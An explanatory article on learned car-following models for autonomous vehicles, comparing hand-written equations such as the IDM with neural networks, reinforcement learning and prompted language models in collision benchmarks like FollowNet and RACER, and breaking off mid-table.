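# Learned car-following models for autonomous vehicles, and their collisions and unsafe braking without driving rules

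## How a car follows another, and how a model of it is learned and scored

Car-following is the part of driving in which one vehicle adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. A car-following model is a function that takes the rear vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that distance is changing, and returns an acceleration for the rear vehicle. Traffic engineers have written such functions by hand since the early 1950s, mostly to simulate traffic, and versions of them now run in many production cars with driver assistance, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) describe in their survey *Car-Following Models*. A familiar example is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead.

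More recently, researchers have replaced the hand-written function with one that a computer learns, either from recordings of traffic or by trial and error. Learned models often match recorded driving more closely, but in simulation several have hit the car in front. Engineers have tried to prevent such crashes with hand-written rules. Arithmetic explains most of why a model can fit the data well and still crash.

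### One step of following

Call the vehicle in front the leader and the vehicle behind it, which the model controls, the follower. Write $v$ for the follower's speed, $v_l$ for the leader's, $s$ for the gap from bumper to bumper, and $\Delta v = v_l - v$ for the relative speed, which is positive when the gap is opening. (Many papers use the opposite sign.) Li, Halatsis and Stern (2023), in *RACER*, write the model as a mapping from these three quantities to an acceleration:

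$$a(t) = f\big(s(t),\ \Delta v(t),\ v(t)\big)$$

The acceleration changes the speed, the speed changes the gap, and the new values go back into the function. With a time step $\Delta t$, often a tenth of a second, the update is

$$v(t+\Delta t) = v(t) + a(t)\,\Delta t$$

$$s(t+\Delta t) = s(t) + \big[v_l(t+\Delta t) - v(t+\Delta t)\big]\,\Delta t$$

The second line uses the new speeds. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) requires this because a simulation that moves the car at its old speed can produce a crash into a stopped leader even when the underlying model is collision-free.

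### The Intelligent Driver Model

The hand-written model that learned ones usually have to beat is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In the notation above it reads

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT - \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}$$

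| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) |
| $T$ | desired time headway | 1.6 s |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap at standstill | 2 m |
| $a_{\max}$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable deceleration | 1.67 m/s² |

The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road, with full acceleration from rest and none at the desired speed. The last term represents braking and compares the actual gap $s$ with a desired gap $s^*$, which consists of the standstill distance, a part that grows with speed, and a part that grows when the follower is closing in.

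For example, a follower is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 m behind a leader travelling at 18 m/s. The empty-road part is $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$. The desired gap is $2 + 32 + 18.1 = 52.1$ m, so the braking part is $(52.1/40)^2 = 1.70$. The acceleration is $0.73 \times (0.87 - 1.70) = -0.60$ m/s², which is gentle braking. After a tenth of a second, the follower is travelling at 19.94 m/s and the gap is 39.81 m, and the model repeats the calculation with these values. If the leader had also been travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap would have been 34 m and the follower would have accelerated slightly, at 0.11 m/s².

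The square in the braking term matters for safety. A follower at 20 m/s with a stopped car 80 m ahead must brake at an average of $20^2/(2 \times 80) = 2.5$ m/s² to stop in time. The closing-speed part of the IDM alone produces 3.7 m/s², and braking harder than necessary reduces the braking needed afterwards. At 200 m, the follower needs 1 m/s² and the same part produces 0.6 m/s². Treiber and colleagues show that braking in both cases tends towards the comfortable value $b$, and that the model would lose this property if the exponent were 1 or less.

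In simulations by Jin, a car controlled by the IDM at 120 km/h began to slow more than 1,000 m before a stationary leader, while a standard stopping-distance formula gives about 366 m. The car also rolled backwards briefly at the end of the stop. People don't drive this way, but these errors are not rear-end crashes.

### Learning the function instead

Engineers have long tuned the five IDM parameters to recordings. For any positive values of these parameters, the IDM brakes harder as a follower closes on its leader. A neural network, which is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions with many adjustable weights, can fit a function with a much freer shape, so it does not have this behaviour built in.

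Imitation learning sets those weights by training the network to copy recorded drivers. The training program gives the network a recorded state, compares its output with the acceleration the driver chose, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times. Some networks, such as the LSTM, take in a sequence of past states instead of a single one. The training does not explicitly penalize collisions. Recorded drivers also rarely crash, so the network gets few examples of the last seconds before a crash or of how to avoid one.

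Reinforcement learning does not need a recorded correct acceleration for each situation. A simulated follower tries out accelerations, a formula written by the designer gives each result a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the function to favour actions that lead to a higher total reward. DDPG is a common choice because it handles continuous actions such as acceleration. The formula may reward staying close to a recorded driver's gap, or it may reward safety and comfort directly. The designer also decides how much a crash lowers the reward, if at all.

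### Time headway and time to collision

Researchers commonly use two measures of danger, both in seconds. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, $s/v$. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, $s/(v - v_l)$, and is defined only when the follower is faster than the car ahead. According to the National Academies, Hayward introduced time to collision in 1972 to measure how severe a traffic conflict is. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) gives 1 to 3 s as the usual range of thresholds for a risky time to collision.

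*Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) spells out the assumptions behind the measures. Headway corresponds to a leading car that stops instantly, and time to collision corresponds to two cars that keep their present speeds.

Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 9 m apart. The headway is 0.3 s, far below the roughly one second that a human needs to react. The time to collision is undefined because the gap is not closing, so an alarm based on it would stay off. Now the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. By then the gap is 6 m and closing at 6 m/s, so the cars collide after one more second.

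In the opposite case, a follower at 30 m/s is 45 m behind a leader at 10 m/s. The headway is 1.5 s, close to the normal value in the IDM. But the time to collision is 2.25 s, and the follower has to brake immediately at 4.4 m/s² to avoid contact.

Definitions vary between papers, so their numbers are not always comparable. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025), for instance, measures headway from front bumper to front bumper, which includes the lead car's length. For a 5 m car at 20 m/s, that adds a quarter of a second.

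### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded state and predicts the next acceleration. It then receives the next recorded state regardless of its prediction, so its errors affect only the score. In a closed-loop test, the model's own accelerations move the car. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (Kesting and Treiber, 2008) describes the usual set-up, in which the follower starts at the recorded speed and gap, the leader repeats its recorded motion, and the model sets the follower's acceleration from then on.

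Training and testing often differ in whether they are open-loop or closed-loop. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) fits its models to recorded acceleration, an open-loop target, and then runs them step by step behind a replayed leader. Papers can also use these terms differently. *NOVA* (2026), which searches for readable car-following formulas in traffic data, uses "open-loop" for a 30-second simulation in which the formula's own output moves the car. That test is closed-loop by the definitions used here.

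An open-loop test measures the error in acceleration, usually as a mean squared error or its square root, the RMSE. A closed-loop test also measures the error in the gap and the collision rate, which is the share of simulated events in which the gap falls to zero. *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of more than 80,000 recorded car-following events, scores models on gap error and collision rate together, because a model can predict gaps accurately and still be poor at avoiding collisions. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) uses much the same measures and adds the error in speed.

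Acceleration error is the score most likely to mislead. Suppose a model's errors are random, with an RMSE of 0.40 m/s². That is a realistic figure: when Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, fitted the IDM to recorded accelerations, they were left with errors of 0.36 to 0.45 m/s². Now add a constant bias of 0.05 m/s², so that the follower always accelerates a little too much. The RMSE rises from 0.400 to 0.403, which nobody would notice. But a constant acceleration error shifts position by half its size times the square of the time. After 15 s that is

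$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 15^2 \approx 5.6 \text{ m}$$

if nothing corrects it, and after 30 s it is 22.5 m. Compare an error that flips between +0.4 and −0.4 m/s² every tenth of a second. Its RMSE is eight times as large as the bias, and it moves the car by about 0.3 m in the same 15 s. What counts is whether the errors cancel, and the RMSE contains no information about that.

Treiber and Kesting point out that a model that never accelerates or brakes, whatever the leader does, still fits recorded accelerations reasonably well, because real drivers accelerate only slightly most of the time. In a simulation, a car driven by this model could crash or stand still forever, depending on how it started.

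Gap error reveals this, and Kesting and Treiber prefer it for a related reason. Fitting a model to the gap also brings its average speed into line, whereas fitting it to speed can leave a distance error that keeps growing. But squared gap error penalizes being 5 m too far and 5 m too close equally, even when the recorded gap is 5 m and being 5 m too close means a crash. Dividing the error by the recorded gap helps somewhat, because the same 5 m then counts far more at short range, but only a collision count shows that a crash occurred.

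### Feedback and compounding error

The 5.6 m figure applies only if nothing corrects the error, and a sound model does correct it. Suppose the same bias of 0.05 m/s² is added to the IDM behind a leader at a steady 20 m/s. An unbiased follower would settle at a gap of 36.4 m, but the biased one moves closer. The braking term grows as the gap shrinks, and at about 35.1 m the extra braking cancels the bias, so the error stops growing at roughly 1.4 m.

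That correction requires the acceleration to depend on the gap, in the right direction and strongly enough. A follower that responds only to relative speed cannot make the correction. If it brakes by 0.4 m/s² for every metre per second of closing speed, the bias leaves it permanently 0.125 m/s too fast, and the gap shrinks by 7.5 m every minute. Some of the oldest hand-written models had this defect. Treiber and colleagues point out that they did not brake for a small gap as long as both cars had the same speed. A learned model can have the defect only in some states, which makes it harder to find. Its response to the gap can even have the wrong sign in some states, so that it accelerates more as the gap shrinks.

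A learned model has a second problem, called compounding error. Small errors move the follower off the recorded path and into states that are rare or absent in the training data. The model's outputs are unreliable there, so its errors grow and move the follower into even less familiar states. An open-loop test cannot reveal this, because it takes each new input from the recording, which returns the model to familiar states.

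A related problem arises when a model only predicts traffic and doesn't control a car. *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction* (2026) predicts the gaps and speeds of vehicles that no sensor observes. It recommends calculating positions from the predicted gaps, because positions calculated from predicted speeds accumulate enough error over time to predict a collision that never happens.

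### Copying drivers and controlling a car

Whether a simulated crash counts against a model depends partly on what the model is for. Most hand-written models exist to simulate traffic, and Jin notes that nobody had systematically examined whether they would be provably safe as controllers. A model used for simulation should reproduce what people do, including leaving short gaps and braking late, so it can be a defect if its simulated drivers never crash. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which a leader brakes on a script in front of an IDM follower. The default settings produced no contacts because the model keeps such large gaps, and the researchers had to vary its parameters from timid to aggressive before they could use the simulation to study risk.

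A controller, by contrast, must avoid a crash whether or not a human would have, and copying human driving faithfully does not guarantee that. *NOVA* gives one reason. A driver's recorded acceleration already reflects a delay between seeing and acting, and a formula fitted to it lacks the time cushion that the driver had. *NOVA* therefore presents its result as a description of human behaviour, not as a safe controller. Some likeness to human driving is still useful, because traffic-signal timings assume ordinary braking distances, as Jin observes, and a car that brakes in unexpected places can surprise the driver behind it.

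I think the distinction is a weaker excuse for collisions than it may seem, because a simulated driver who hits the car ahead far more often than real drivers do is also a poor copy of them.

### What "driving rule" can mean

Researchers who add rules to a learned model do quite different things under that name.

Some put conditions on the shape of the function. The rational driving constraints used by Li and colleagues require, among other things, that acceleration never increase with the follower's own speed and never decrease as the gap widens. These two conditions rule out responses with the wrong sign, but they don't specify how hard to brake at a given distance. A model that returned zero acceleration in every state would satisfy both, and Treiber and Kesting warned about a car that behaves this way.

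Other rules set a minimum distance, either fixed or growing with speed. These rules also appear to matter in hand-written models. In *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025), three models with an enforced minimum, including the IDM, had no collisions, while two models without a minimum crashed in 2 of 60 sequences. The researchers suspect the missing minimum caused the crashes. A minimum distance in metres can still be too short at high speed. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) examined a controller that met such a criterion but followed very closely on fast roads, and replaced the criterion with a minimum headway of 0.4 s.

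A minimum distance also has to be physically achievable. Jin analyses a model that keeps a headway of 1.6 s but may brake at no more than 2 m/s². At 30 m/s, it starts to brake for a stationary leader at a spacing of 55 m, but it needs 225 m to stop. A formula for safe distance therefore has to include speed and braking capacity, and formal proofs of safety start from such formulas.

A braking threshold overrides the model only when a danger measure crosses a set limit. The override in *NOVA* forces a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² whenever the time to collision drops below 1.5 s. It reduced the crash rate to 2.5 per cent over 30-second runs, and with it the model had the smallest long-horizon speed error of those tested, although the IDM still crashed less. Some crashes are still to be expected, because braking at 2 m/s² from a time to collision of 1.5 s avoids hitting a leader at constant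 speed only if the closing speed is 6 m/s or less.

Finally, a driving rule may be a law. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pipes's 1953 model, one of the earliest for car following, took its minimum headway from a suggestion in the California vehicle code. A learned model is not given such a rule unless someone expresses it as a number and builds it into the training or the controls.

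## Lower gap error and more collisions in the FollowNet benchmark

Researchers have used neural networks to model car-following for more than twenty years, and Chen and colleagues give a short history in *FollowNet*. A feed-forward network from 2003 used two hidden layers to compute an acceleration from the gap, the relative speed, the follower's speed and its desired speed. Its output depended only on the current inputs. In 2007 Panwai and Dia compared several such designs and ranked them by accuracy. Other researchers later added the driver's reaction delay.

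A recurrent network also carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so its output can depend on the last few seconds of driving. Qin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A CNN-LSTM Car-Following Model Considering Generalization Ability*, list what each new recurrent design improved. The first one, from 2017, reproduced stop-and-go waves better than the IDM. The gated recurrent unit, a variant from the same year, predicted the follower's speed more accurately than the IDM and a feed-forward network. In 2018 an LSTM was better than an ordinary recurrent network at capturing asymmetry, the tendency of drivers to accelerate and brake differently in similar situations. A 2020 model that predicts several future steps at once reproduced trajectories better than the IDM and an LSTM.

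Qin and colleagues then put a convolutional layer, which picks out patterns across neighbouring time steps, in front of an LSTM. Over 100 test periods, the combined model's mean squared error in speed was 76.0 per cent lower than the IDM's and 55.3 per cent lower than that of the LSTM alone. In simulations of two sample drives, none of the three models always kept a gap above the distance given by a simple safe-distance formula.

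Car-following models based on transformers, which weigh all past time steps against one another, appeared in 2022 and did best on long sequences. No single model has been best across newer studies. In *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025), an LSTM with added information about the driving regime had 18.4 per cent less gap error than a plain LSTM at medium and high speeds, but slightly more at low speeds. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* tested eight learned models on about 4,000 seconds of shuttle data. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, did better than the LSTM and the transformer on a combined score for accuracy, stability and similarity to the recorded trajectory.

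The papers use different measures, and none of these improvements is a reduction in collisions. Researchers knew collisions were a problem, and in 2018 Yang and colleagues combined a feed-forward network with a hand-written safe-distance model to avoid them.

### The FollowNet test

*FollowNet* gave five models the same data and counted their collisions. Chen and colleagues extracted 80,908 events from five public datasets, each with one follower behind the same leader for at least 15 seconds:

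- HighD: drone video of German motorways.
- SPMD: a connected-vehicle trial by the US Department of Transportation, in two parts called DAS1 and DAS2.
- NGSIM: camera recordings of the I-80 freeway in California.
- Waymo and Lyft: recordings by self-driving cars, with automated and human-driven vehicles in the same traffic.

All models used the same random split of each dataset, with 70 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 15 per cent for testing.

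Two of the models, the IDM and the Gazis-Herman-Rothery (GHR) model, are hand-written. GHR is a family of equations from around 1960 in which acceleration is proportional to relative speed. The other three are a plain feed-forward network, an LSTM and a DDPG follower. All five take the gap, the follower's speed and the relative speed as inputs and return an acceleration. The test runs each model in closed loop behind a replayed leader.

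The table gives the mean squared gap error in square metres, with the number of test events that ended in a collision in brackets.

| Data (test events) | GHR | IDM | Plain network | LSTM | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighD (1,881) | 23.8 (0) | 27.5 (0) | 24.1 (75) | 22.9 (7) | 38.5 (0) |
| SPMD DAS1 (2,499) | 549.7 (0) | 369.0 (0) | 56.0 (291) | 70.7 (274) | 199.4 (0) |
| SPMD DAS2 (3,637) | 119.9 (0) | 138.7 (0) | 24.1 (87) | 22.5 (56) | 89.3 (0) |
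| Waymo (216) | 45.5 (0) | 39.2 (0) | 16.8 (10) | 13.8 (1) | 33.9 (0) |
| NGSIM (289) | 62.2 (0) | 55.0 (0) | 29.0 (1) | 23.9 (5) | 46.9 (0) |
| Lyft (about 3,610) | 178.0 (0) | 104.3 (0) | 26.1 (0) | 25.7 (0) | 87.0 (0) |

The contrast between gap error and collisions is sharpest on DAS1, where the average gap is only about 25 m. The plain network's error of 56 means its gap was typically off by 7.5 m, while the IDM's error of 369 means its gap was typically off by 19.2 m. The IDM is therefore a poor description of how these people drove, but it never hit the leader, whereas the network did in 291 events.

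(The preprint by Chen and colleagues labels the collision rates as per cent, and the journal version as per thousand. Since 291 of 2,499 is 11.6 per cent, or 116 per thousand, the journal version is right.)

The recorded drivers presumably completed all of these events without a crash. At 15 seconds per event, the DAS1 test covers about 10.4 hours of car-following, so the plain network crashed roughly 28 times an hour.

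A lower gap error also does not show which of the two networks is safer. On NGSIM, the LSTM had a lower error than the plain network but five collisions to its one, although these counts are too small to mean much. On HighD, the networks had little advantage in accuracy. The GHR equation had a slightly lower error than the plain network and no collisions, while the plain network had 75.

Chen and colleagues also ran a longer test, on 30-second events from HighD. The three models that had no collisions in the 15-second test again had none. The plain network's collision rate rose from 4.0 to 8.6 per cent, and the LSTM's from 0.4 to 7.1 per cent, or 14 of about 197 events. Chen and colleagues describe the results as similar to those of the 15-second test, which is true of the ranking by gap error but hardly of the LSTM's collision rate. Compounding error would produce such an increase. The longer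 events may also be harder, since cars that stay in a drone's view for 30 seconds are probably in slow, dense traffic.

*FollowNet* also reports minimum time to collision, which can be a misleading measure of safety. On DAS1 it is 29.7 s for the IDM and 69.5 s for the LSTM, even though the LSTM crashed in 11 per cent of the events. Time to collision falls to zero in any crash, so these figures are presumably averages over many events, which would hide the crashes.

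### Why the equations did not crash

Chen and colleagues fitted the IDM and trained the plain network to minimize the same quantity, squared gap error. The two models differ in the behavior they can produce at short range.

In the IDM, the desired gap is at least the standstill distance $s_0$ when the follower is at least as fast as the leader. When the actual gap shrinks to $s_0$, the braking term is therefore at least 1 and the acceleration cannot be positive. At half that gap, the braking term is at least 4, and the follower slows at $3a_{\max}$ or more. This holds for any positive parameter values, so fitting the model to data cannot remove this braking response.

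Some of this protection is only theoretical, because the IDM can command harder braking than a car can achieve. With the typical values, it commands 58 m/s², about seven times a car's limit, when a follower at 10 m/s is 2 m behind an equally fast leader. In ordinary following, the IDM rarely gets that close at that speed because it starts braking much earlier.

The GHR model is the more surprising case, because it has no minimum distance and does not react to the gap unless the relative speed differs from zero. In a simple version without reaction delay, the acceleration is $a = c\,\Delta v/s$. The relative speed is also the rate at which the gap changes, so both sides can be integrated:

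$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{c}{s}\,\frac{ds}{dt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v(t) = v(0) + c\,\ln\frac{s(t)}{s(0)}$$

The logarithm falls without limit as the gap shrinks, so the follower's speed reaches zero while some gap remains. With $c = 10$ m/s, a follower that starts at 10 m/s and 25 m behind the leader stops no closer than 9.2 m, no matter how the leader brakes. A reaction delay, or a response that grows more slowly as the gap closes, would remove the guarantee that the follower stops before hitting the leader.

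A network has such a term only if it learns one, and training it only to minimize squared gap error does little to produce one.

The short events may make this worse. Drivers differ in the gap they like, and over 15 seconds most of them keep roughly the gap they started with. A network can therefore score well by matching the leader's speed and hardly reacting to the gap. The IDM, with one set of parameters for the average driver, instead pulls every follower towards the same gap at a given speed. This makes it less accurate, but it also corrects a drift towards the leader. This explanation fits both the IDM's large errors and the jump in the LSTM's collisions over 30 seconds, but the benchmark did not test it.

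### The collision penalty

DDPG is also a neural network, and it had no collisions on any of the datasets. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \max\!\left(-\log\left|\frac{s - s_{\text{rec}}}{s_{\text{rec}}}\right|,\ 1\right) + \text{penalty if the gap has closed}$$

where $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded gap. A crash brings the penalty and also ends the event, so the follower loses the reward for every remaining step, which would have been at least 1 each.

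The floor of 1 also helps to explain the larger gap error. If the logarithm is natural, it exceeds 1 only when the relative error is below 37 per cent, so errors of 10 m and 20 m on a recorded gap of 25 m earn the same reward. The two supervised networks were trained directly on mean squared error, which weights the 20 m error four times as heavily as the 10 m error.

The follower had no collisions, but its ride was also too rough for it to be a usable controller. Its average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 33.4 m/s³ on HighD, compared with 0.04 m/s³ for the LSTM. At that rate, acceleration changes by 3.3 m/s² every tenth of a second, which passengers would not tolerate.

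Reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent collisions. In *Adaptive Kalman-based hybrid car following strategy using TD3 and CACC* (2023), a follower trained with TD3, a later algorithm related to DDPG, had 58 collisions in 6,840 test events. Two strategies that combined TD3 with a conventional cooperative cruise controller did better; one had a single collision and the other had none. Supervised networks can also be trained to avoid collisions. *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments* (2024) adds a collision penalty to the squared-error loss of an LSTM. *FollowNet* has no supervised network with a collision penalty and no DDPG follower without one, so its results cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the algorithm.

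### The data on which nothing crashes

No model collided on the Lyft data, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the large gaps in that dataset are the reason. The relative speeds they report support this explanation. The average is around 2 m/s in most Lyft events, and a follower closing in at that speed throughout an event would shorten the gap by only 30 m in 15 seconds. A follower that started more than 30 m back could therefore avoid a crash without responding to the leader at all.

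The zeros in the Lyft row are therefore weak evidence of safety for any of the models. The paper does not explain why the plain network crashed almost five times as often on DAS1 as on DAS2, even though the gaps are similar. The IDM's squared error is also 2.7 times as large on DAS1, so the events in that dataset may be harder to follow.

### A language model with rules in its prompt

In *GenFollower*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced the trained network with a general-purpose language model. Every half second, the program describes the last four seconds of driving in words and numbers, and the language model returns the following car's next speed with an explanation. They tested it on 100 Waymo events from *FollowNet*.

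| Model | Gap error (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 14.2 | 30% |
| LSTM | 15.7 | 2% |
| GPT-4 with prompt | 20.1 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 with prompt, fine-tuned | 22.4 | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 with prompt | 25.7 | 8% |
| DDPG | 35.9 | 0% |
| IDM | 37.3 | 0% |

GPT-4 looks like the best compromise here, with about half the IDM's error and no collisions, but its prompt contains driving rules. The gap must stay positive, and the follower must be slower than the leader when the gap is below 2.5 m and stationary when it is below 1 m. GPT-3.5 received the same rules and still crashed in 8 per cent of the events, or 6 per cent after training on 50 recorded examples. Rules in a prompt influence the output but don't guarantee that it will follow them. The test also covered only 100 events, and a model that crashes in 3 per cent of events would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing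 them all without a collision.

These language models are also old, and newer ones may well follow the rules more reliably. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) lists obstacles to letting any such model control a car: the computing power required, the risk of made-up answers and the difficulty of analysing the result mathematically.

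In *FollowNet*, a plain network trained by the same procedure crashed in 4.6 per cent of the Waymo test events. The plain network here crashed in 30 per cent of 100 events, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of events alone. Yet its gap error was slightly lower, at 14.2 compared with 16.8. Anyone choosing between the two networks by gap error would have picked the one that crashed more than six times as often.

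### Hand-written equations that do crash

The IDM and the GHR model had no collisions, but some other hand-written equations have crashed. In *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, the two that crashed were the optimal velocity model and an extension of it, in 2 of 60 sequences. The optimal velocity model assigns a target speed to each gap and accelerates in proportion to the difference between target and actual speed. The original version crashed so often in early simulations that the researchers switched to another target-speed function and added a safe distance to it.

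That lowered the target speed at short range but did not change how strongly the follower responds. The fitted multiplier was 0.83 per second, so a follower 3 m/s above its target speed brakes at 2.5 m/s² whether it has 10 m left or 1 m. The extended model adds a response to relative speed, which matters mainly in an emergency and should help in this situation. But here too, fitting for accuracy effectively removed the response, reducing it to 0.001, the smallest value allowed, because relative speeds in congestion are mostly small and the term did little to reduce the average gap error.

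However, those 60 sequences contain about two hours of driving, so the two models crashed about once an hour, compared with 28 times for the plain network on DAS1. The LSTM on HighD crashed at about the same rate as the two models, with seven crashes in nearly eight hours. The traffic differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the shape of the function matters more than whether a person or a computer produced it.

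Recent work has begun to account for collisions when searching for a model. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, from October 2026, uses a GPT-5.6 agent to propose equations. The selected equation had 8 to 22 per cent less gap error than the best of eleven established equations when the researchers fitted each model separately to every trajectory. The selected equation's response to relative speed grows as the gap shrinks, as in the GHR model.

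The search still treats crashes leniently. Its loss is the gap error multiplied by one plus the share of events with a collision, so an equation that crashes in 5 per cent of events can offset the penalty with a gap error about 5 per cent lower. A separate filter rejects an equation only if it crashes in more than 5 per cent of events. The plain network would pass this filter on five of the six *FollowNet* test sets, all but DAS1.

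### When zero collisions is the wrong answer

Zero collisions may not be ideal, because engineers also use car-following models to estimate how dangerous a road is, and a model that cannot crash may underestimate the danger. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* makes this point about the IDM, which had no contacts at its default settings. With varied driver parameters, 30.2 per cent of 4,200 braking tests ended in contact. When the leader braked at 6 m/s², starting 12 to 20 m ahead, the share rose from 22 to 60 per cent as the follower accelerated harder into the gap. The IDM can therefore crash if its parameters describe an aggressive driver and the leader brakes hard enough.

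In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) checked the objection against real crash records. They simulated five signalised junctions in Leeds for five hours each, once with the hand-written Wiedemann model and once with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They then fitted a curve to the smallest times to collision among the near misses in each simulation and extended it to zero to estimate how often crashes should occur.

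The crash rate predicted from the learned model's near misses was within the statistical range of the police records at all five junctions, or at three when the researchers pooled the simulation runs. The two hand-written models, the Wiedemann model and the IDM, produced no crashes and gave no usable prediction at any junction. Liu and colleagues used default parameters, and earlier studies that tuned the Wiedemann model to the site had more success. But tuning requires recordings from the junction, so it isn't possible for a junction that hasn't been built.

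The learned model had no crashes at three of the five junctions. At the other two it had 1 and 27 in five simulated hours, equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with fewer than three in police records. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain many near misses and hardly any crashes, so the model learned how people get into dangerous situations but not how often those situations end in a crash.

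## A network that fits cruise-control data and crashes when it drives

The plain networks in *FollowNet* could respond to the gap in any way that lowered their error, even in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues trained an LSTM called RACER on recordings of a car under adaptive cruise control, with a penalty for responding to the traffic in the wrong direction. They compared it with an LSTM trained without the penalty, which predicted the recorded accelerations well but hit the car ahead when it controlled the following car.

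### Three conditions on acceleration

The penalty enforces the rational driving constraints, which are conditions on the slopes of the car-following function:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial v} \le 0, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial s} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial \Delta v} \ge 0$$

Each slope shows how acceleration changes when one input changes and the other two stay the same. Acceleration must not rise with the follower's speed, and it must not fall as the gap widens or as the relative speed increases.

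Li and colleagues describe the conditions as critical for safety, but took them from a review about traffic jams, Wilson and Ward's *Car-following models: fifty years of linear stability analysis* (2011). The review examines whether a small disturbance dies out or grows as it travels back along a line of cars. In *Mechanisms for spatio-temporal pattern formation in highway traffic models* (2008), Wilson had already called the same conditions "necessary constraints for rational driver behaviour". In *Criteria for convective versus absolute string instability in car-following models* (2011), Ward and Wilson impose them only near equilibrium, where all cars travel at one speed with equal gaps. There, the conditions ensure local stability, meaning that a slightly disturbed follower eventually returns to its old gap behind a steady leader. The derivation does not involve hard braking.

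A textbook chapter by Treiber and Kesting, *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, lists very similar conditions and adds a minimum gap, which RACER's penalty leaves out. They call even this longer list "necessary but not sufficient". They write that a model must also brake within physical limits and account for braking distance growing with the square of speed.

### Turning the conditions into a penalty

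By applying the chain rule, a computer can calculate the slope of a neural network's output with respect to any input. Li and colleagues calculate the three slopes at every training state and add any violation to the usual squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(a_i-\hat a_i)^2 + \lambda_1\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial \hat a_i}{\partial v_i}\right) + \lambda_2\max\!\left(0,-\frac{\partial \hat a_i}{\partial s_i}\right) + \lambda_3\max\!\left(0,-\frac{\partial \hat a_i}{\partial \Delta v_i}\right)\right]$$

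Here $a_i$ is the recorded acceleration, $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction, and the weights $\lambda$ determine how much a violation counts. If an extra metre of gap lowers the predicted acceleration in some state by 0.03 m/s², that state's share of the loss increases by $0.03\lambda_2$. If the extra metre raises the predicted acceleration or leaves it unchanged, no penalty is added.

RACER takes two inputs, a sequence of recent states and the current state. The penalty uses only the slopes with respect to the current-state input. But when the gap shrinks, the latest values in the sequence also change, and the penalty does not restrict how the network responds to them. The network could therefore satisfy all three conditions as the penalty checks them and still respond to a shrinking gap in the wrong direction.

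### Ten minutes of cruise control

The recordings come from an experiment by Gunter and colleagues, who drove seven production cars with ACC behind a lead car that followed a planned sequence of speeds. GPS receivers recorded both cars ten times a second. Li and colleagues trained their models on runs in which the lead car's speed oscillated, and report results for one car, a full-size saloon, at the minimum and maximum gap settings of its ACC. They had about ten minutes of driving (just over 6,000 rows of data) and kept 10 per cent, about a minute, for testing.

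They compared RACER with the plain LSTM, a physics-informed network and a hand-written linear model:

$$a = k_1\,(s - \eta - \tau v) + k_2\,\Delta v$$

The first term moves the gap towards a target of $\eta + \tau v$, which grows with speed, and the second makes the follower brake when it is closing in on the car ahead. Li and colleagues chose this equation because it matched the car's gap and speed better than the IDM did.

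Each model then controlled the follower in closed loop behind the recorded leader. The table gives the RMSE of the simulated drive.

| Setting and quantity | RACER | Linear model | Plain LSTM | Physics-informed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap: acceleration (m/s²) | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.207 |
| Minimum gap: speed (m/s) | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| Minimum gap: gap (m) | 0.261 | 1.470 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
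| Maximum gap: acceleration (m/s²) | 0.221 | 0.614 | crash | 0.227 |
| Maximum gap: speed (m/s) | 0.081 | 1.839 | crash | 0.268 |
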